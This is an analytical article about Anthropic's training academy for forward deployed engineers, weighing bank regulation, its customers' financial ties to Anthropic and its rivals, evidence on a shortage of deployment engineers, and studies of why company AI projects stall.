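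The bank built its assistant in six weeks, half the length of the residency's project work, so 12 weeks looks long enough for a system of this kind. But an assistant that answers from approved guides is much easier to make safe than an agent that works on customers' accounts. The six-week figure also measures only speed. To judge whether the assistant works well, the bank would need to know how often its answers are right and how many customers still phone for help after using it.

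Commonwealth Bank was sending staff abroad to learn from AI suppliers before the academy existed. It opened a technology centre in Seattle in March 2025, and more than 100 of its technologists learned there in the first year. In May 2026 it opened a second centre, in San Francisco, so that its teams could work beside leading AI companies and take what they learned back to Australia (Commonwealth Bank, *Proximity and pace*, 2026). Its engineers in San Francisco could attend the academy's classes there, while a company without an office in the city would have to pay for flights and hotels.

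### What bank supervisors require

A resident at either bank needs to satisfy more than the bank's security team, because banks answer to public supervisors. These supervisors do not usually approve each piece of software, but they hold the bank responsible for controlling the risk and can examine how it did so.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority supervises Commonwealth Bank. The regulator's standard on operational risk, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025 and applies to AI systems as it does to other technology. A bank has to identify its critical operations, such as payments, and decide how much disruption to each it can tolerate. Before relying on an important supplier, it must investigate the supplier and assess the risks of depending on it. If the bank needs the supplier's service for a critical operation, it has to notify the regulator within 20 business days of signing the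 contract.

The standard also covers risks from a supplier's own suppliers. When Commonwealth Bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, it depends on both Amazon and Anthropic. If the assistant for business customers stopped working, customers could still read the guides or call the bank. But if the bank used an agent to decide which payments to block as suspected fraud, a failure could delay thousands of legitimate payments, so the engineer would need a tested way for staff or other software to take over.

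Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) outlines how the bank develops, deploys and manages AI systems, but the bank's own account can't replace an examination by a banking supervisor.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance on the mathematical models banks use, for instance to estimate whether a borrower will repay. They asked that people other than a model's builders test it before use and keep checking it afterwards. The guidance predates modern language models, but the principle suits them well. Morgan Stanley's brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body with legal powers. In 2024, it reminded firms that its existing rules, including those on supervising staff, apply to their use of generative AI.

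Independent testing could take up much of a 12-week project. The resident can collect cases and correct faults, but she shouldn't decide whether her own agent is safe. Anthropic's engineers can't decide that for the bank either, because they work for the supplier. A bank that wants its engineer to finish on time therefore has a reason to nominate a simpler project, such as a tool that helps developers understand old code. She could then earn the badge without taking an agent through the review that a customer-facing system would need.

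### Shares and fees

Two of the three customers have had a direct financial interest in Anthropic's success. Commonwealth Bank bought shares in Anthropic in March 2025, 19 months before the academy opened, when the two companies expanded their partnership. Commonwealth Bank (2025) said the partnership would let its engineers work with Anthropic's experts on new products, including ones to protect customers from scams and fraud.

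The bank first valued its Anthropic shares at A$153 million, or about US$107 million. By the end of June 2026 it valued them at A$1.53 billion, because investors had valued Anthropic much more highly in May. Bloomberg estimated that the holding would be worth about A$3.2 billion if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. The estimate ignored the new shares that Anthropic would issue when it went public, which would reduce the bank's percentage stake.

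Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. By Bloomberg's method, Commonwealth Bank's stake would then be worth about A$2.8 billion if the bank had kept all its shares. The bank earns around A$10 billion a year, so the investment is significant but doesn't dominate its finances.

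The bank's stockbroking business, CommSec, was also to be the main broker for ordinary Australian investors if the share sale went ahead, according to a November 2026 report in Thai on the news site RYT9. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Includes an Australian Public Offer in Planned Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes the same plan and adds that Anthropic did not intend to list its shares in Australia. Information Age's *Australians get chance to buy into Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the offer opened in November and gave investors a week to apply. Commonwealth Bank was therefore a customer of Anthropic, a shareholder in it and the owner of a broker for its shares, all within weeks of sending engineers to its academy.

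Morgan Stanley's interest came from the fees on Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic chose it and Goldman Sachs to lead the sale, with JPMorgan also involved, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. Before Anthropic filed its papers, Private Banker International relayed a *Financial Times* report that Morgan Stanley was the frontrunner for "lead left", usually the most senior position among the banks. The sale raised about $81 billion. At an illustrative fee of 0.5%, the banks would have shared about $400 million.

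These ties are a reason to be careful with praise from the two banks. Anthropic also announced their participation in the same month it filed to go public, when well-known customers would have helped to reassure investors. A measured result, such as how many customers' questions an assistant answers correctly, would be better evidence than an executive's statement. The ties don't show that either bank joined the academy as a favour, though. Both are large companies with an obvious use for engineers who understand AI, and Anthropic would probably have wanted them in the first cohorts anyway.

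Morgan Stanley also had a similar interest in Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were reportedly working with OpenAI on a draft prospectus for its own share sale, according to PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO*.

### Work with Anthropic's rivals

Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey have invested in a business that competes with the work the academy's engineers will do. On 11 May, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company to place its own forward deployed engineers with customers, and named the three consultancies among the investors (OpenAI, 2026). Bain Capital, an investment firm separate from the consultancy Bain & Company, also invested. OpenAI owns a majority of the new company and controls it. The investors together committed more than $4 billion, but OpenAI did not say how much each firm committed.

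The three consultancies may be protecting themselves so that they don't need to predict which AI company will win. If the Deployment Company takes work that a client would once have given to McKinsey, McKinsey at least owns part of that company. If the client prefers Claude, McKinsey can send an engineer from the academy.

Accenture has also made deals with several AI suppliers. A week before its December 2025 deal with Anthropic, it agreed with OpenAI to train staff on ChatGPT Enterprise and build the technology into how its clients work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). In September 2026, it agreed with Google Cloud to provide 1,000 engineers to install AI agents at large customers, IT之家 reported. Anthropic had accurately described itself in December 2025 as one of Accenture's "select strategic partners".

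An Accenture engineer on a Google Cloud project could in principle still install Claude, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer it through their cloud services. Google would presumably prefer her to use its own model, Gemini. Microsoft's interests are similarly mixed, since it earns money when a customer uses Claude on its cloud and also sells its own AI products.

Microsoft presents Novo Nordisk as a customer of its Frontier Company, a division that brings Microsoft's engineers into other businesses. Sid Prabhu, who leads a group working on AI applications at Novo Nordisk, said the drug maker wanted to rely less on "gut-feel decision-making" when developing drugs. He said the economics of drug development would change if it could test ideas earlier and drop the weak ones sooner. This is still a hope, and it will be hard to check for years because a drug that looks promising in 2026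 may not finish its trials until the 2030s.

Commonwealth Bank agreed a multi-year partnership with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in August 2025, five months after it bought shares in Anthropic. *OpenAI signs multi-year partnership with Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2025) reported that engineers from the two companies would work together on detecting scams and fraud, one of the purposes the bank had given for its partnership with Anthropic.

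This could be useful to the bank. Suppose a resident builds a Claude agent that flags suspicious payments while a colleague builds one with an OpenAI model. The bank could give both agents the same 1,000 old payments and count the frauds each one misses and the honest customers it wrongly flags. If OpenAI's model did better, the bank might drop the resident's project even if she had done everything well, and Anthropic would have trained an engineer who helped a customer choose its rival.

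Much of what she had learned would still be useful, since most of the job's skills don't depend on which model the agent uses. This makes the residency attractive even to a firm that has not decided to rely on Claude. Sending engineers to the academy therefore doesn't show that Bain or Novo Nordisk prefers Claude to the alternatives.

### What large, rich firms can show about others

The terms are easier for a large firm to meet than a small one, though Shambhavi's statement that small consultancies are welcome may be sincere. A 20-person consultancy that freed one engineer for the whole programme would lose 5% of its workforce for four days of classes and 60 days of project work. At a rate of $1,500 a day, she would have brought in $96,000 from clients over those 64 days. Deloitte has more than 470,000 people, so one engineer's absence would barely affect it.

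The boutique could avoid most of that loss by having her lead a project for a paying client. But it might have only two or three clients considering Claude, and none with a project ready when a place opens. Accenture also has a business group in regular contact with Anthropic, while a small firm that pays for Claude by credit card may have no account team to ask whether it is eligible.

Small firms have advantages once the project begins. The head of a 20-person company can approve a new agent within an hour, and the company's customer records may all be in one system. A resident at Morgan Stanley could spend six weeks getting permission to use data that an engineer at a small firm could open on her first morning. So if 60% of the residents at large firms get a system into production, the share at small firms could be higher or lower. A small firm may also put an agent into production sooner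 because nobody checked it properly, which would inflate its success rate.

The named employers also had a head start with AI. 董 notes that Commonwealth Bank ranks fourth in the world on the Evident AI Index, which compares banks' use of AI, and is the only Asia-Pacific bank in the top ten. The bank's residents can probably get help from colleagues who have already connected Claude to its systems. An engineer at a regional bank might have to write the first rules on which data an AI model may read, and find someone willing to approve them.

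Corfield told Millward that he wants the academy to serve "every geography, every industry, every segment". The eight named employers are all in consulting, finance or pharmaceuticals. Anthropic says the first cohorts include others, so the range may be wider. Including a hospital, a city council or a family-owned manufacturer would better test whether the training works outside large companies with big technology departments.

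The consultancies could still bring the skill to companies that will never nominate anyone. A manufacturer with 300 employees and no engineer to spare might hire a badge holder for three months. It would be more likely to use a boutique than McKinsey, whose fees many smaller companies can't afford. Whether boutiques get places therefore also matters to the many smaller companies that might hire them.

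When Anthropic awards the first badges, it could publish separate figures for employers with fewer than 500 staff, showing how many engineers they nominated, how many it accepted, and how many of their systems were still in use six months after the residency ended. If it published only a total for all employers, a few hundred badges at Accenture and Deloitte could hide how few small firms had taken part.

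## Whether there is a shortage of deployment engineers

Anthropic justifies the academy by saying that people who can make AI work inside a company are extremely hard to find. Employers in many industries make similar complaints, and economists have learned to be wary of them. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) describes decades of warnings about a shortage of American engineers, and says these warnings did not fit the data on pay and employment. The US National Science Foundation issued such warnings in the 1980s, and its head eventually apologised.

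Complaints of a shortage can also come from firms that pay badly. *How to define labour shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, cites research which found that Russian companies reporting shortages paid less than average, and did not raise pay or train more people when they ran short.

### What counts as a shortage

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going wage and conditions. A firm that offers $120,000 to engineers who can earn $180,000 elsewhere will struggle to hire, but that doesn't show a shortage of engineers.

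People also use "shortage" more loosely. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) lists five meanings, including that a country has fewer scientists than it needs. Only one tends to correct itself. When employers can't fill the jobs they are offering, they raise pay, and more people enter the field. Companies may "need" more forward deployed engineers in the sense that they would do better with them, but that need won't draw people into the field unless companies offer jobs at attractive pay.

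Higher pay also makes some employers give up on hiring. When American grocery stores began opening pharmacies, the industry ran short of pharmacists. Barnow and colleagues report that demand then fell as pay rose and jobs became harder to fill.

A shortage can nevertheless last for years. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) explains how, using the American market for engineers and scientists in the 1950s. Demand was rising so fast that pay never caught up. Each pay rise would have been enough to fill the previous year's posts, but by then employers had created more.

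Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many related jobs at once. For a single job it is fairly simple. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts. Employers raise pay by *kX* thousand dollars a month, so a large *k* means that they react quickly. Growing demand adds *e* posts a month. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts *a* engineers and makes employers drop *b* posts. Then:

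monthly change in *X* = *e* − *k*(*a* + *b*)*X*

The shortage settles at *e* ÷ *k*(*a* + *b*) unfilled posts, where pay rises remove vacancies as fast as growing demand creates them. Suppose demand adds 100 posts a month, and each extra $1,000 in pay attracts 60 engineers and eliminates 40 posts. If employers raise pay by $1,000 a month when 500 posts are unfilled, the shortage stays at 500. If they raised pay by twice as much for each unfilled post, the shortage would settle at 250, though pay would still rise by $1,000 a month. With the original pay response, the shortage would shrink by about a fifth each month if demand stopped growing.

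A shortage of this kind should therefore lead to pay that rises faster than in comparable jobs, more vacancies, and vacancies that stay open longer. Employers are also likely to recruit harder, train their own staff or accept less experience. Even with these signs, Barnow and colleagues found no precise line between a shortage and a market where hiring is merely difficult. They also point out that American statistics put all computer programmers in a single occupation. So anyone studying a specialised engineering job has to rely mainly on private counts of job advertisements.

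### How many jobs employers advertise

In the best-known count, advertisements for forward deployed engineers on the jobs site Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, an increase of 729%, according to figures that Indeed gave to *Business Insider* and that Exponent repeated. Indeed's advertisements for all software developers rose 14% over the same 12 months (Burleigh, 2026, *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing*).

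Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements, found even faster growth. According to Fore, it found that advertisements for deployment engineers rose more than 1,000% between January and August 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, while advertisements for technology jobs in general rose 13%. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* gives a separate count from active job listings, and Bloomberry analysed 1,000 advertisements and also estimated how fast the number of such advertisements was growing.

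The most recent monthly figures are for India. Indeed found nearly 19 times as many advertisements for forward deployed engineers there in June 2026 as a year earlier (IANS, *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold*, 2026).

| Count | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberry | One year, reported in January 2026 | Nearly 13 times as many |
| LinkUp | 2022–23 to early 2026 | About 300 to more than 5,000 |
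| Indeed | April 2025 to April 2026 | 643 to 5,330 |
| Lightcast | January–August 2025 to January–August 2026 | More than 11 times as many |
| Indeed, India only | August 2025 to August 2026 | More than 6 times as many |

Four companies using different methods all found very rapid growth, so an error by one of them is unlikely to explain it. The exact rates are less reliable. Fore reported Lightcast's finding that advertisements were up more than 4,600% on 2023, which would put the 2025 level at roughly four times that of 2023. But Lightcast had earlier told IT Brew that advertisements quintupled in 2024 alone. Both figures can be right only if advertisements barely grew or even fell in 2025, when Bloomberry and Indeed found them soaring. Lightcast probably changed its search terms or compared different months.

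Growth may now be slowing. In India, the increase over the previous year fell from nearly 19 times in June to nearly 16 times in July and just over 6 times in August. Some of that fall could come from comparison with busier months in 2025, but Indeed also said demand had eased since June. Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* (2026) found that American web searches for the job title peaked at about 19,500 in May 2026 and then stayed between 15,800 and 17,100 a month. Searches are a better measure of curiosity than of hiring, but if employers' demand has also levelled off, Arrow's model implies that any shortage should already be shrinking.

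### What the counts leave out

The percentages are so large partly because the job was rare. Indeed's count rose by 4,687 advertisements in a year. An occupation with 100,000 advertisements would add 13,000, nearly three times as many, by growing only 13%.

One job can also appear in several advertisements. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics* (2026), a report on detectives and criminal investigators in Texas, counted 21,436 advertisements for 7,024 distinct jobs, or about three for each. If Indeed's figure contained repeats at the same rate, the 5,330 advertisements would represent fewer than 1,800 jobs. Repeats would not affect the growth rate unless they had become more common, as they could have if employers began advertising the same job in more cities.

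LinkUp's count probably includes some jobs that aren't for deployment engineers, because it covers any listing with the term "forward-deployed engineer" or "forward-deployed architect" in its title or description. For example, it could include a listing for a salesperson who would work alongside a company's forward-deployed engineers.

Some job advertisements don't correspond to a particular vacancy. On 8 September 2026, Valletta found 77 forward deployed jobs open at Palantir, with a median age of 452 days, and 72% of them were more than six months old. Valletta warns that some dates may be wrong because Palantir seems to have moved old records into a new system. Palantir probably keeps the advertisements open to collect applications continuously. One standing advertisement can lead to several hires, so counting advertisements may also understate demand. Palantir does want these engineers,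 since forward deployed jobs made up 22% of everything it had opened in the previous 90 days.

### Whether pay is rising

Lightcast found a median advertised salary of more than $188,000 for forward deployed engineers, about 30% above the roughly $145,000 for other software engineers. A growing gap would be evidence of a shortage, but high pay alone is not, because some jobs pay well even when employers can fill them.

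No published series follows this gap over time. Bloomberry's median was $173,816 in January, and Indeed's average base salary was $171,911 in April, according to LeadDev. Lightcast's September median of $188,000 is 8% to 9% higher, but that doesn't establish that pay rose during the year, because the three companies collect different advertisements and Indeed's figure is an average rather than a median.

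Seniority probably explains much of the pay gap. LinkUp describes forward deployed engineering jobs as requiring senior engineering skill. Suppose junior engineers earn $110,000 and senior engineers $180,000, whatever their title. If half of ordinary software advertisements are for senior staff, their average pay is $145,000. If 90% of advertisements for forward deployed engineers are for senior staff, their average is $173,000. The gap would be $28,000 even though no employer paid extra for the specialism.

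Travel would account for some of the rest, because people usually want more money for spending up to half their time away from home. Location would too, because Exponent names New York as the largest American centre for the job and San Francisco as the second, and both are expensive cities. Forward deployed engineers also need AI skills, and software developers with those skills already earn more, Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, told a *Fortune* conference, as reported by Burleigh. That would be evidence of strong demand for AI skills in general.

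The clearest evidence of a shortage is the pay at the top of the market. In September, Anthropic was advertising $280,000 to $320,000 for its own forward deployed engineers, the highest range Valletta found for the title. A company does not pay that much if it can easily find equally good people for less. But Anthropic had only three advertisements for these engineers, and it competes for staff with other very rich AI companies, whereas a manufacturer that wants someone to automate its invoices is hiring in a different market.

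### How long jobs take to fill

The only published estimate of how long it takes to hire a deployment engineer is three months. *Forward deployed engineer demand quadrupled*, by Kim, gives this estimate without any data to support it. Kim co-founded Paraform, which sells a service for hiring faster.

Valletta's figures on the age of open advertisements can't replace it. The median was 91 days at Databricks, a data software company, and 26 days at Anthropic, but jobs drop out of such a count as soon as they are filled. Suppose a company opens ten jobs a month, fills nine of them within a week and takes a year to fill the tenth. On a typical day, about 14 jobs would be open, 12 of them the slow ones. Someone who looked only at open jobs would conclude that the company struggled to hire, although it filled 90% of its jobs within a week.

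Even if the three-month figure is reliable, it could have two explanations. Jobs can stay open that long because candidates turn down offers, as in a shortage, or because employers turn down candidates, as in a weak job market. PropertyCasualty360's *Hiring demand for AI skills outpaces candidate interest* (2026) reports Indeed's view that hiring was taking longer across the American economy because employers could be choosy. Knowing how many offers engineers refuse would help distinguish between the two.

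### Why layoffs haven't filled the gap

Technology companies have laid off many people who might apply for these jobs. TelecomLive's *As layoffs across technology industry cross over a lakh* (2026) cites Indeed's figures alongside a count by the tracking site Layoffs.fyi of more than 115,000 job cuts so far in 2026. If one in 20 of those people could do the job, there would be 5,750 candidates for the 5,330 advertisements.

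The true share may be lower, because the cuts include recruiters, salespeople and managers, and many programmers have never dealt with a customer. LinkUp found that entry-level listings of all kinds had fallen by about 70% from their 2022 peak, so the people having the most trouble finding work are often the least qualified for a senior job. So there can be a shortage of experienced engineers who are good with customers even during mass layoffs.

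Qualified people and employers may also fail to find each other. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026) draws on details from more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers. Experienced engineers complained that employers never replied. Recruiters had given up on unsolicited applications because so many were AI-written junk, some of it from fake candidates. Köllő and colleagues explain that when matching works badly, an economy can have high vacancies and high unemployment for a long time. Training more engineers wouldn't solve that problem, although a trustworthy badge might help recruiters identify genuine candidates.

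### Old jobs with a new title

A software company that usually advertises for 40 implementation consultants might call them forward deployed engineers in 2026. The number of advertised jobs for forward deployed engineers would rise by 40, even though the company was looking for the same workers as before.

There is good evidence that some companies have given the title of forward deployed engineer (FDE) to existing staff. According to Salesforce, Sarah Khalid had been a "Success Architect" there for three years when the company restructured her team. "I didn't plan on becoming an FDE," she said. Chris Slovak of Unframe told LeadDev that the title lets service firms find work for engineers left idle because AI now does much of their programming. Zelinger, the former Palantir engineer, told IT Brew that some start-ups were copying Palantir whether or not its methods suited them. At Databricks,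 all 94 of the forward deployed jobs Valletta found were in Professional Services Operations, the kind of department where software companies have long put their installation staff.

A small sample of job advertisements suggests that most use the title accurately. Uvik Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Index* (2026) examined 27 advertisements from 19 employers in August. In 22 (81%), the engineer would both work closely with customers or in the field and build software for real use. If the same share of Indeed's 5,330 advertisements were genuine, that would be about 4,300, nearly seven times the total count in April 2025. Loose use of the title could not then explain most of the growth.

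But a job can meet the definition without being new. Before 2025, plenty of people were already building software at customers' offices under other titles, such as solutions engineer. Measuring the relabelling would require counting advertisements for all these jobs together, which none of the published counts does. If the total had barely changed while forward deployed engineers took a growing share, most of the boom would be a change of name.

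### Ten thousand engineers and 5,330 advertisements

Anthropic's target of 10,000 engineers is nearly twice the 5,330 advertisements Indeed counted in April, but that doesn't show the academy will produce far too many. Anthropic hopes to reach the 10,000 gradually by the end of 2027, while Indeed counted the advertisements at one point, and employers keep replacing them with new ones.

If employers kept 5,330 advertisements up at any time and each ran for three months, they would advertise about 21,300 jobs a year. If each ran for one month, they would advertise about 64,000. Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026) reports a study's estimate that 17,000 forward deployed engineers work in the United States. Even allowing for jobs abroad, employers are unlikely to be hiring more people than that each year, so many of the advertisements are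 probably repeats or standing invitations to apply.

Some hires also create vacancies elsewhere. If Databricks hires an engineer from Palantir, Palantir then has a vacancy, and the two companies still have the same number of engineers between them.

The academy's residents already have jobs, so most won't apply for deployment engineering vacancies. The programme could still ease a shortage if employers train their own staff rather than hire. A bank, for example, might send one of its programmers to the academy instead of advertising for a forward deployed engineer. If one resident in five replaced an outside hire, 10,000 residents would reduce the number of vacancies by 2,000. The bank might then need to replace the programmer, but after so many layoffs a new one should be easier to find.

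For most of the others, the effect would be harder to see in job counts. A software engineer at Novo Nordisk might return able to build much better agents, without any change in her title or in the number of jobs advertised. If a rival hired her once she had the badge, the vacancy would just move from the rival to Novo Nordisk.

### A real shortage or a fashionable title

The best evidence for a real shortage is how employers are behaving. They are offering $300,000 for an engineer, which costs far more than renaming a consultant. Valletta counted six forward deployed jobs at Anthropic, including two managers and a sales specialist. Four of the six had opened within the previous month, so the company was building a new team. Employers are also training their own staff, which Barnow and colleagues list as one response to a shortage. Adam Moore, a recruiter, told LeadDev that the supply of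 current and former Palantir engineers is limited. The study reported by Washington Technology found that only 2,000 of the 17,000 American engineers had consistently produced documented results with AI, so an employer that insists on such a record has few people to choose from.

Fashion better explains how suddenly the title spread. Before July 2025, Americans searched for it no more than about 450 times a month. That July they searched for it 3,781 times, according to Valletta. Companies' need for engineers can't have grown eightfold in a month, but a new job title's fame can. Fashion also explains why Salesforce could create forward deployed engineers by reorganising a team, and probably accounts for a good part of the growth in advertisements.

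Experienced people who can install AI systems are probably hard to hire, and a temporary shortage of the kind Arrow and Capron described is plausible, but the advertisement counts exaggerate its size. Tracking pay for the same kind of engineer over time would give better evidence. If pay for senior forward deployed engineers rose 15% in a year while pay for other senior engineers rose 3%, the case for a shortage would be strong. If both rose 3%, employers would be finding the people they wanted without raising pay faster than for other engineers, and the surge in advertisements would seem to be mostly existing jobs under a new name.

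Such a shortage might not last until the academy reaches its target. When American oil companies ran short of petroleum engineers in the early 2000s, they raised starting pay, according to Freeman and Salzman. By 2015 universities were producing five times as many graduates in the subject as a decade earlier, which was more than the industry was hiring, and oil prices had fallen. Those students needed years to qualify, whereas an experienced programmer can finish the academy's residency in about three months. Other companies are adding engineers too. The consultancy Cognizant has set up a unit that aims for 5,000 certified engineers, according to Forrester. By late 2027, engineers who have just earned their badge may face a lot of competition for jobs.

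## Whether skilled engineers are what company AI lacks

Even if forward deployed engineers are scarce, training more of them will help companies only if the lack of such people is what holds their AI projects back. Anthropic's argument rests on four premises, though the company doesn't set them out as a list:

1. AI models are already good enough to do valuable work inside companies.
2. Companies want to use them.
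3. Companies lack people who can install them.
4. Training can supply those people.

Millward reported Anthropic's ambitious claim that companies can now redesign whole processes around AI models, which they could previously use only to improve the way they already worked.

### Whether the models are good enough

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 of its normal tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% meant it could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

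Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

These scores don't mean that AI can do two-thirds or four-fifths of the staff's work. Hong and colleagues note that models may earn their marks on the easier parts of a task, and that in October every piece of work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who had early access to Fable 5.2, called it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He excluded work with other people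 from that comparison, and added that using a computer is only part of most jobs.

But a company can benefit from a model that couldn't replace anyone. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. The assistant used GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than any a company would buy now. It helped because it did one narrow job and a person read each suggestion before sending it.

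So the models are good enough for many tasks if someone checks the work, but not yet for most whole jobs. This helps Anthropic's case, because somebody has to work out which tasks are suitable and who will check the results.

### Whether companies want to use AI

Companies are buying AI. In early 2026, Anthropic had seven times as many customers spending over $100,000 a year on Claude as a year earlier, CRN reported. But Joe Schmidt, a partner at the investment firm a16z, compared large companies to a grandparent with a new iPhone. "They want to use it, but they need you to set it up," he told LeadDev.

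Their staff may be less keen. Estrada (2026) noted in *Microsoft's Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* that Microsoft's Copilot assistant is far from ubiquitous in business. For *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average.

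Managers can increase chatbot use without any engineer. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that chatbots could affect. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% used them, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not.

### What studies of company projects have found

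In August 2025, newspapers around the world reported that 95% of company AI pilots had failed. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at an MIT project on AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They found that 60% of organisations had considered AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had a successful system in production.

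The 5% is therefore a share of all the organisations, most of which had never run a pilot. Among those that had, one in four succeeded. The researchers counted a system as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference, so they relied on impressions rather than financial accounts. People at conferences aren't a random sample of business leaders either. The study predates the agents that companies were installing in late 2026, and its headline figure is now mainly of historical interest.

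Another of its results is awkward for Anthropic. Companies that worked with an outside supplier got their tools into use about twice as often as those that built them alone. If that is right, an engineer at a consultancy may have a better chance of getting a tool into use than one inside a drug maker. But companies may have hired outsiders for the projects they cared about most, which would have done better anyway.

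Later evidence still shows little financial return. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, put the return for American companies outside tech at zero in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, wrote that the finding "rocked Wall Street". An overall result can hide a few firms that installed AI well among many that barely tried. Yotzov and colleagues had also found that more than 80% of firms saw no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Executives in that study expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years.

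Humlum and Vestergaard's study helps explain why access alone achieves so little. They linked the Danish workers' answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%. Workers mostly opened these tools when they chose to, and nobody had built them into how the workplace ran, which is what the academy's engineers would try to do.

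None of these studies can separate a lack of skill from a lack of interest or a badly run company. *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 start-ups by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrandt Koning (2026), comes closer. The researchers showed a random group of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Both groups could buy the same models, so the difference came from knowing what to do with them.

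This is the best evidence for Anthropic's view that companies lack know-how and that teaching can supply it. But a start-up is an unusually favourable place to test that view, because its founder can change how everyone works without asking anyone else.

### Other reasons projects stall

In a study for the research organisation RAND, James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry (2024) asked 65 experienced data scientists and engineers why AI projects fail. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* reports that 84% named a cause that lay with the organisation's leaders, such as asking for the wrong thing or losing interest before the work was done. Most of those interviewed were not managers, so they may have been too ready to blame the people above them. But few would have had a reason to exaggerate the role of unclear aims in particular, and the finding fits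 reports from Palantir's engineers that customers often name the wrong solution.

A good engineer can help with an unclear aim. At the fictional bank, she can recommend clearer card statements instead of an agent, but an executive may still want an agent because a competitor has one.

Poor data was another common complaint in the RAND interviews. How much an engineer can help depends on what is wrong with the data. She can connect payment records and client details that sit in two systems, but she can't recover the reasons for past refund refusals if the bank's clerks never wrote them down. The bank may then need to record new decisions for months before it can test an agent properly.

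Cost is a weaker explanation, and it is weakening further as prices fall. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, from $13 to about $1 for the same work. The newest models remain expensive, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Suppose running a top model on one card dispute costs a bank $2 and saves a clerk about 16 minutes, worth roughly $10 at $40 an hour. The model pays for itself there, but it wouldn't on a task that costs the same to run and saves only one minute, worth 67 cents. An engineer who tests a cheaper model on the same cases may find that it is good enough, so the cost of many projects also depends partly on the engineer's skill.

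Model errors matter most when the work is slow to check. If a clerk needs 28 minutes to verify a draft that would have taken her 30 minutes to write, even an agent that is nearly always right saves her at most two minutes. An engineer can choose tasks where checking is quick, but can't make every task quick to check.

Perhaps the strongest alternative to Anthropic's explanation is that companies add AI without changing how people work. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries for *The state of AI in 2025*. Only 39% said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all. The 6% or so who reported the largest benefits were nearly three times as likely as the rest to say their company had fundamentally redesigned how people work. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning companies, and well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. But economists have found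 the same pattern with earlier technologies.

### The productivity J-curve

When American factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many gained little because they kept the old layout, in which one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how the large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

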